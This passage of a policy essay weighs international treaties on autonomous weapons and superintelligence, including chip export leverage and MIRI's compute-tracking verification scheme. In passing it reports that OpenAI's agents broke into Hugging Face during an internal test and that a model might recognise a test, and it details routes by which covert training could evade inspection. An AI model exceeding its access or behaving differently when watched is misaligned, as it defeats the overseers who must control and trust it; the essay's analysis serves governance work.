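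The argument that rivals would not comply is the hardest to answer. Senator Ted Cruz has made a version of it about AI in general, saying that if "killer robots" are inevitable, he would rather they were American than Chinese (Common Dreams, 2026). Supporters of a treaty reply that an unregulated market would also arm terrorists and repressive police forces, so a country would still be in danger if it kept its own weapons. That is a good reason for the United States and China to want common rules, but a weaker one for Estonia to accept rules that Russia rejects.

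In February 2023 the United States offered a non-binding alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which covers military AI in general. Governments that endorse it say they will use the technology in line with international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems properly and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. More than fifty countries have endorsed it.

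A declaration can spread good practice quickly, and armies that follow this one would probably have fewer accidents. But it prohibits no weapon, and each government judges its own compliance. Russia and China have not endorsed it, so it has the same gap in membership as a treaty among willing states, and it creates no legal duties. It also depended on the goodwill of the administration that wrote it, and less than three years later the United States voted against a mild UN resolution on military AI.

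### One absent country

When a member of the mine ban treaty destroys its mines, those mines can no longer hurt anyone, even if Russia keeps its own. A treaty on autonomous weapons would likewise reduce some harm with each country that complied. A ban on superintelligence would not work this way because, if Miotti is right about the danger, the first such system would threaten everyone, including people in countries that had obeyed the ban.

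Because frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, a superintelligence treaty that included neither country would mostly bind governments with no such development to stop. If only one of the two joined, it would fear losing the race and would be under pressure to leave, as Poland and Finland were.

Other limits on frontier AI could work with fewer members. If Europe, Canada and Australia required independent testing before anyone could sell a model there, a developer that wanted those customers might sell the tested version everywhere, because maintaining two versions costs more. The rule would then affect American companies even if the United States didn't sign. But it would cover only the models that companies sell. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a developer could likewise build a superintelligent system without ever selling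 it.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to stay out. Nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligent system, it says, and a leader who knew that would want to help enforce the ban. The page suggests that people who expect defection imagine a leader who sees a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. A reckless government might take that bet, but the page argues that the real odds are nothing like this.

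The page argues that the other powers could deter a government that still disagreed. If the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all said they would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival, even a sceptical leader would probably hold back. The page accepts that enforcement might require military force, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

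This is a reasonable answer to the problem of a small holdout, but not to that of an absent leading power, because it assumes that the United States and China have already joined. No coalition could treat either of them as the United States treated Iran. The page's other example, North Korea, also fits poorly, because North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law. According to the page, it has never used them because its leaders don't want to die. Such restraint is enough to prevent a nuclear war, but campaigners fear the building of superintelligence itself.

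The argument also depends on leaders accepting a particular estimate of the risk. Most governments that worry about AI probably hold something closer to the view the page rejects, that the technology is dangerous but very valuable, and a treaty would have to work for them too.

### What the middle powers could withhold

Middle powers (states with diplomatic or industrial weight that do not lead in the technology) make things that frontier developers need, which gives them an advantage the landmine campaigners' allies never had. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which use mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Taiwan manufactures most of the chips. South Korean firms produce most of the fast memory that sits beside them, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals and much of the other equipment.

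A coalition of these governments could license chipmaking machines, memory and finished chips only for buyers that accepted the treaty's limits on training and let inspectors verify compliance. A country that refused would keep the chips it already had, but it would struggle to replace them or add more. The coalition would need only a few governments, but losing even one essential supplier would weaken it. Landmines had no such bottleneck, since any country with a modest arms industry can make them.

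However, the plan has serious problems. It would work slowly, because existing data centres would keep running and developers could use them to train more capable models as methods improve. The Dutch, Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers also depend on American companies, which design most of the leading AI chips and supply software and components that are hard to replace. Washington could answer an embargo with one of its own, and could remind South Korea, Japan and Taiwan that they rely on American military protection. China has fewer such ties with these countries, but a cut-off would give it more reason to finish building its own supply chain.

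These governments also profit from the AI boom they would interrupt. South Korea's public position, for example, is far from a threat to withhold memory chips. When its president, Lee Jae Myung, spoke about AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, he concentrated on sharing its benefits fairly and offered to host a global AI hub, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

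Representative Greg Casar has suggested using the same kind of pressure from the American side. He argues that the United States should set its own limits without waiting for an international agreement, to show that it is serious. Since Chinese models benefit from American technology, he expects these limits to slow dangerous development in China as well, and export controls could slow it further. The weakness is that Beijing might not see the two measures together as good faith, because cutting off China's chips may look like an attempt to win even if the United States makes a concession by restricting its own companies.

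The middle powers' exports are therefore more useful for starting a negotiation than for enforcing a ban. Even a limited threat, such as delaying licences for new machines, would give them a claim to be consulted about an agreement that the United States and China might otherwise write alone.

### Who has asked for control?

The closest thing to a group of willing states on frontier AI appeared on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement called A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They included the heads of government of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and Spain, the presidents of South Africa and the European Commission, and leaders from Kenya, Kazakhstan,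 Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at launch, though it remains open.

The statement calls for transparent safety protocols from companies, mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It also calls for governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. Its most ambitious request is for UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. WAM (2026) reported that Guterres welcomed the initiative and repeated that request.

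The statement is not binding and does not define the thresholds. Governments that joined the Oslo Process had already committed to a ban on cluster munitions, whereas the leaders who signed this statement have agreed only to explore an institution. Some might support binding limits on training, while others may want little more than shared testing standards. Campaigners should find out what each signatory would support before counting them as a core group for a treaty.

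Finland's president launched a call for international control of AI eight months after his country left the landmine treaty. These positions are consistent, since Finland can want limits on a technology it does not lead in while rejecting limits on a weapon it may need. But they show how much a government's enthusiasm for binding rules depends on what it would have to give up.

President Emmanuel Macron's speech to the General Assembly the next day makes France's absence less surprising. He wanted countries to be able to audit AI models independently and called for cooperation on AI in defence, space and cybersecurity. But he also said that a race to build frontier models was under way and that France meant to take part. Because France is trying to catch up, it has its own reason to distrust a limit. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was more critical of the race, accusing a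 handful of companies of running it with "no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN.

President Trump told the same meeting, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He said the United States would watch the technology closely and try to stay ahead safely. The White House accord that technology executives signed later that month fits this approach. Like the 2023 declaration on military AI, it is voluntary. It is also narrower, since its promises come from companies in one country and other governments have no way to object if a company breaks them.

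### A bargain like the nuclear treaties

If a superintelligence ban needs the United States and China, campaigners could try to start with those two. Sanders made this case at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly, where he said he wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate an AI treaty when they met. He told people who thought this impossible that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had very different political beliefs but reached a nuclear arms agreement because both understood that a nuclear war would benefit neither country.

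The comparison with nuclear arms control has strengths. In 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other. Their countries were adversaries, and nobody had to shame them into it. Nuclear arms control also developed in steps. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned most nuclear tests in 1963. Washington and Moscow capped their long-range missiles in 1972 and did not destroy any until later. They agreed early that they wanted to avoid a nuclear war and spent decades arguing about how. AI negotiators would not need to settle every threshold and definition before they met.

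But Reagan and Gorbachev began from a shared belief, which they declared together in 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Trump has told the General Assembly almost the opposite about superintelligence, that whoever wins it "wins". Two governments can bargain over a danger they both see, but they have little to trade if one of them sees a prize instead. The most useful thing campaigners could get from a summit may be a joint statement like the one from 1985, long before a treaty text.

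Another difference is that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles only after living with nuclear weapons for decades and coming close to using them over Cuba. Both had large arsenals by then, so agreeing to limits didn't require either to give up hope of winning outright. A superintelligence ban would require two countries to stop before either had the technology, when each might still think it could be first.

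The nuclear treaties were also no more permanent than the landmine treaty. The United States left the 1987 agreement in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it. A treaty with only two main parties ends when one leaves, whereas the landmine treaty continued after losing five members.

Trump and Xi met in Washington that September, and their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. As the CCW's experience shows, governments can agree to talk without agreeing to limit anything. But the dialogue has an advantage over the CCW because only two governments have to agree on what to do next. A modest first result might be a promise to tell each other about serious incidents. This would require little of either government and would give them some practice in exchanging information they would rather keep to themselves.

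The United States and China might agree on AI limits that protected their lead and then press other countries to obey them. Governments that had no part in the talks would resent this, as many non-nuclear states still resent the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. That treaty won wide support partly because it promised the others access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement between the two countries would probably need a similar promise.

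The origins of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggest that willing states could start the process and leading powers could negotiate the treaty. In 1958 Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, began urging the General Assembly to support limits on their spread. The Assembly adopted an Irish resolution unanimously in 1961, and the United States and the Soviet Union later drafted most of the treaty. Finland and Norway could try something similar by turning their statement into a resolution that asks Washington and Beijing to negotiate limits and report back to the Assembly. The United States would probably vote against it today. Ireland needed three years to win its resolution, and the treaty took another seven.

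## Could compliance be checked?

An inspector could examine a military drone and still not know whether it was autonomous, because the difference may lie entirely in its software. Researchers have instead proposed recording who ordered each attack, but the elements that states adopted in September 2026 appear to leave all checking to each government. Large AI training runs are easier to find because they need thousands of specialised chips. But MIRI's draft sets its limits so low that a prohibited run could fit in a small building, and better training methods would make such a run smaller every year.

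### Why inspecting a drone is not enough

Inspectors could check a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles fairly easily by looking for a place where a person might sit. The coalition's treaty would instead leave remotely piloted drones legal, and Gubrud and Altmann (2013) explain in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* why this makes inspection much harder. A remotely piloted drone may already find, track and rank targets by itself and wait only for an operator to approve the strike. Removing that last step "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". An army could therefore declare its drones to be under human control and keep an autonomous mode ready for the first day of a war.

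Inspectors could ask to read the software, but few governments would show foreigners the code of a weapon they rely on. Reading it might not establish compliance anyway. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, points out that even well-documented code is hard to interpret, and that a state could obscure or encrypt it. The state could also install a different version after the inspectors left.

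Compliance often can't be determined from an attack itself. Armed forces are building more autonomy into their weapons, but public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in a particular strike, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

Gubrud and Altmann expected the most powerful autonomous weapons, such as swarms meant to destroy ships or tanks, to need long testing in fully autonomous mode, which a state could not easily hide. The cheap conversion of an existing drone to operate autonomously would be harder to detect, and it is also the kind of violation that small armies and armed groups could manage.

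### A record of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann's solution was to stop looking for autonomous weapons and check for human control instead. A state would have to be able to prove, after any attack, that a person had ordered it. Their system would work as follows:

1. The operator's console saves the video and data the operator saw, the commands, and a view of the operator's hands. It also saves codes from physical keys held by the operator and the commander.
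2. A tamper-proof device on the console turns this record into a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. The device stores the hash with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its design would be public.
3. A second glass box on the weapon logs the moment of firing and receives the hash from the console.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically to collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the operation. The state keeps the records.
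5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record. It must match the hash, and the command must come before the shot.

The system protects military secrets well, since the state hands over a record only when there is a reason to ask for one. But Gubrud and Altmann concede that it cannot easily prove that a particular person gave the command. It also covers only registered weapons and assumes that governments would accept monitoring devices on their weapons and consoles. Jamming could also make it hard for investigators to distinguish a lawful attack from an illegal one. Armies want autonomy partly because an enemy can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and if the link failed just after a lawful command, the hash would never reach the weapon.

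The 2013 proposal also required a human decision for each use of force, with narrow exceptions such as missile defence. The more permissive two-tier approach lets a commander release some autonomous weapons within limits on time, area and targets. A record for such a weapon would need to show the limits the commander set and where and when the weapon struck. Such a record may be easier to collect than proof of a command for every shot, because the weapon could store it without a working radio link.

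Gubrud thought the prospect of an investigation would deter states from using fully autonomous weapons. That seems optimistic for a state already fighting a major war, which may fear other things more than an investigation. He also wanted to keep diplomats from adopting the excuse that a ban "would be nice, but it's unverifiable", and his proposal does answer the claim that nobody could check anything.

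### Governments checking themselves

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states that have joined it to determine whether a new weapon they are developing or buying would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Boulanin, in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, notes that these reviews take considerable money and technical skill, which gives states a strong reason to share methods and test results.

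The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 encouraged governments to share their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It also called for a new review after any modification that significantly affected how a weapon picks its targets, which would include a software update that removed the operator. But the government that wanted the update would also conduct the review.

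The September text seems to contain even less. When In den Bosch summarised the adopted elements for the CCW's parties a week later, he mentioned no inspections or other international checks. The December draft had required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. On 3 September, In den Bosch said he had cut one of the last paragraphs, probably the one on investigations, to its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Human Rights Watch listed traceability among the cuts, and without it even a government's own investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a system chose a target.

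Türkiye and Russia made clear that they would accept little outside checking. Türkiye said for the record that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data (United Nations transcript). Russia told the Review Conference's preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves what forms human control takes, according to another transcript. If every government can define human control for itself, an inspector has no standard to apply.

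The campaigners' own proposals in 2026 put little emphasis on inspection. Stop Killer Robots wanted to make reviews and testing legal duties, but each government would still examine its own weapons. The two provisions the ICRC proposed adding in August both concerned targets. This was defensible, because a demand for inspectors would have given Russia and the United States another reason to refuse. There are also precedents for bans without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann list the bans on blinding lasers and on expanding "dumdum" bullets among the rules that states regularly respect even though the rules include no compliance measures.

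### What an AI inspector could see

Training a frontier model leaves much more physical evidence than changing a drone's software. It takes specialised chips from a handful of suppliers, housed together in data centres that need a great deal of electricity and cooling.

A training run of 10^26 operations over 100 days would need about 12,000 Nvidia H100 chips at full speed, or perhaps 30,000 at the speeds developers achieve in practice. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 30,000 chips alone would use about 20 megawatts. Satellites can find a data center that size, and the local power company would know about it.

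But MIRI would prohibit runs a hundred times smaller. Training with 10^24 operations over the same 100 days would take about 300 chips, costing about $9 million at the price MIRI uses. They would draw about 200 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket. A satellite would not detect that, and a power company would not notice it unless told what to look for. MIRI sets the limit low to be safe, but this gives up much of the visibility that makes AI training easier to monitor than drones, so inspectors would have to know where the chips were.

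### Following the chips

MIRI's agreement therefore starts at the factory. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would carry out most of the checks:

1. The agency monitors the factories that make AI chips, and members shut down any that it cannot monitor. It also tracks sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, which need its approval.
2. Each member moves every cluster larger than sixteen H100s into a monitored facility. There must be few enough facilities for the agency to watch them all.
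3. Before a run of more than 10^22 operations, the developer submits its code and data and estimates how many operations it will use. The agency's staff can examine sensitive data on site, and both American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run.
4. During the run, the agency can ask for copies of the partly trained model. It can pause the run if it finds something alarming.
5. Each facility must be able to show that its chips are not doing prohibited training or research, or it must close. The agency may limit how quickly chips exchange data, because large training runs depend on fast connections.
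6. A member that suspects cheating can request an inspection at short notice, and a government that receives an inquiry has five days to respond. Whistleblowers can report in confidence, while the United States and China keep watching each other with their own intelligence services.

The companion draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses a different agency and adds practical details. Governments would have 120 days to find their clusters and move them. Inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within twelve hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A developer could go ahead with a proposed training run if the agency had neither responded nor asked for more time within 30 days. This rule protects developers from a slow bureaucracy, but an overworked agency could let runs go ahead without examining them.

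Much of this has been done before with other technologies. MIRI cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras and sensors, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's short-notice inspections. The fifth step is the least developed. An inspector would have to tell from a chip's activity whether it was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, preferably without learning commercial secrets. MIRI's 2025 agreement would have its agency develop better methods for this, and MIRI suggests that the United States and China test verification together before they accept binding limits.

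The fourth step, pausing a dangerous run, depends on noticing the danger in a partly trained model. This is difficult if the model can recognise a test, as Bengio has warned, and nuclear inspectors don't face this problem.

### How long would the thresholds last?

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in December 2025 that training becomes about 6 times more efficient each year, though the figure is very uncertain. If MIRI's thresholds stayed the same, a capability that once required a prohibited training run could later require only a monitored run, and eventually only a run that nobody has to report.

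This would take about 2.6 years if efficiency grew sixfold a year (log(10^24 ÷ 10^22) ÷ log(6)), or about 4.2 years if it grew only threefold.

The limit on hardware would weaken sooner, because clusters of up to sixteen H100s can stay unmonitored. The table shows how many operations it would take to match the capability of a run that originally needed 10^24, and how long one of these clusters would need to perform them at full speed.

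| Years after the agreement | Operations needed at 6 times a year | Time on sixteen H100s | Operations needed at 3 times a year | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4 months | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 3 weeks | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3 days | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 weeks |

Training runs below full speed in practice, so these times might double or triple. Even then, at the faster rate, somebody with a small legal cluster could secretly complete an equivalent run in a couple of months by the second year. Most of the runs in the table would still break the reporting rule, but no inspector would be there to detect the violation.

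These figures assume that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate under the agreement. Improvement would probably slow, because MIRI's proposal would restrict the research that produces it and developers could no longer test new methods on the largest models. The calculation also assumes that methods developed for large models work equally well on small runs, and that a cheater can obtain them. It doesn't show whether a model trained with 10^24 operations is dangerous. If it isn't, the thresholds could weaken for some time before anyone was at risk.

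MIRI's agreement lets the agency update the thresholds, and test new models in secret to work out what the thresholds should be. In an emergency the agency's director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China each have a veto on the council, so either could let a stricter limit lapse. Under the companion draft, if the council could not agree within 24 hours, a majority would decide.

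Lowering the thresholds would also affect more people each time. A well-funded university laboratory owns a cluster of about sixteen H100s. To keep the original two-year margin at Epoch AI's rate, the limit would have to fall to a single H100 after about a year and a half. Within three years it would cover ordinary home computers, which MIRI wants to leave alone. The design therefore depends on the restrictions on research, which inspectors would find hardest to enforce because a better training method can be an idea in someone's head.

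Negotiators could at least write a schedule of falling thresholds into the treaty. Countries that wanted looser limits would then have to win a vote to stop the reductions, instead of just waiting for a fixed threshold to become less restrictive.

### What the thresholds miss

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and no treaty can recall the copies. A violator could improve one of these models instead of training a new one, and could begin as soon as the treaty took effect, without waiting for training to become more efficient. MIRI's proposal would limit such further training to 10^23 operations, but an unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks at full speed.

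Models can also improve without further training, when people give them better instructions, connect them to other software or let them work on a problem for longer. A training threshold doesn't measure any of this. The companion draft explicitly excludes prompting and other techniques that don't change the trained model from its definition of frontier training methods. The exception is practical, because a government could hardly license the way people write instructions, but it means a model could become more dangerous after inspectors had approved it.

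Covert data centres are a more familiar problem. Tracking new chips would not locate all of the very large number that companies bought before any agreement existed. Governments would need to compare sales records with the chips found in declared facilities and look for any that were missing. A cheat might also spread training over many small clusters. The companion draft prohibits this, and MIRI would restrict research on training across distant sites, but inspectors would still have to recognise that several clusters that each looked legal were working together.

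These gaps would matter less early on. A country that had just declared its chips would find it hard to hide thousands of them, along with the engineers who knew how to use them. Whistleblowers and intelligence services would probably discover a large secret programme before a small one, so the gaps would become more dangerous if a small programme were enough to build the AI that the treaty restricts.

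### Can a treaty do without inspectors?

The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions rely mostly on openness. According to Gubrud and Altmann, members report the weapons they are eliminating, pass laws with penalties and consult one another, and both treaties allow inquiries into suspected violations. They consider the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, published by non-governmental organisations, to be the treaties' real verification system. These measures are enough because one member's cheating does not undo what the others have done.

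An autonomous weapons treaty could probably work the same way for weapons aimed at people and ordinary military targets. A hidden autonomous mode does most of its harm when an army uses it, and investigators can examine each use. Gubrud and Altmann thought weapons that could upset the balance between major powers would need stronger measures, which states could add later.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which Aguirre considered a better model than the landmine treaty, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for most of the two decades after signing it. The world survived that violation, but if Miotti is right about the danger of superintelligence, a ban on it would have to catch violations before anyone used the technology.

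Inspectors would only have to catch each violation soon enough for other governments to stop it. A whistleblower's tip might arrive in time if a small cluster needs two years to complete a prohibited run, but probably not if the cluster needs three weeks.

More modest AI rules could work with less verification. If a treaty required developers to test models before release, outsiders could repeat many of the tests afterwards, and the rule would still serve its purpose if one company were dishonest. Campaigners could also start their own version of the landmine monitor before any treaty exists, by tracking data centres, chip sales and reported incidents. This record would also help advocates of a ban, because inspectors will have more chips to find the longer governments wait to count them.
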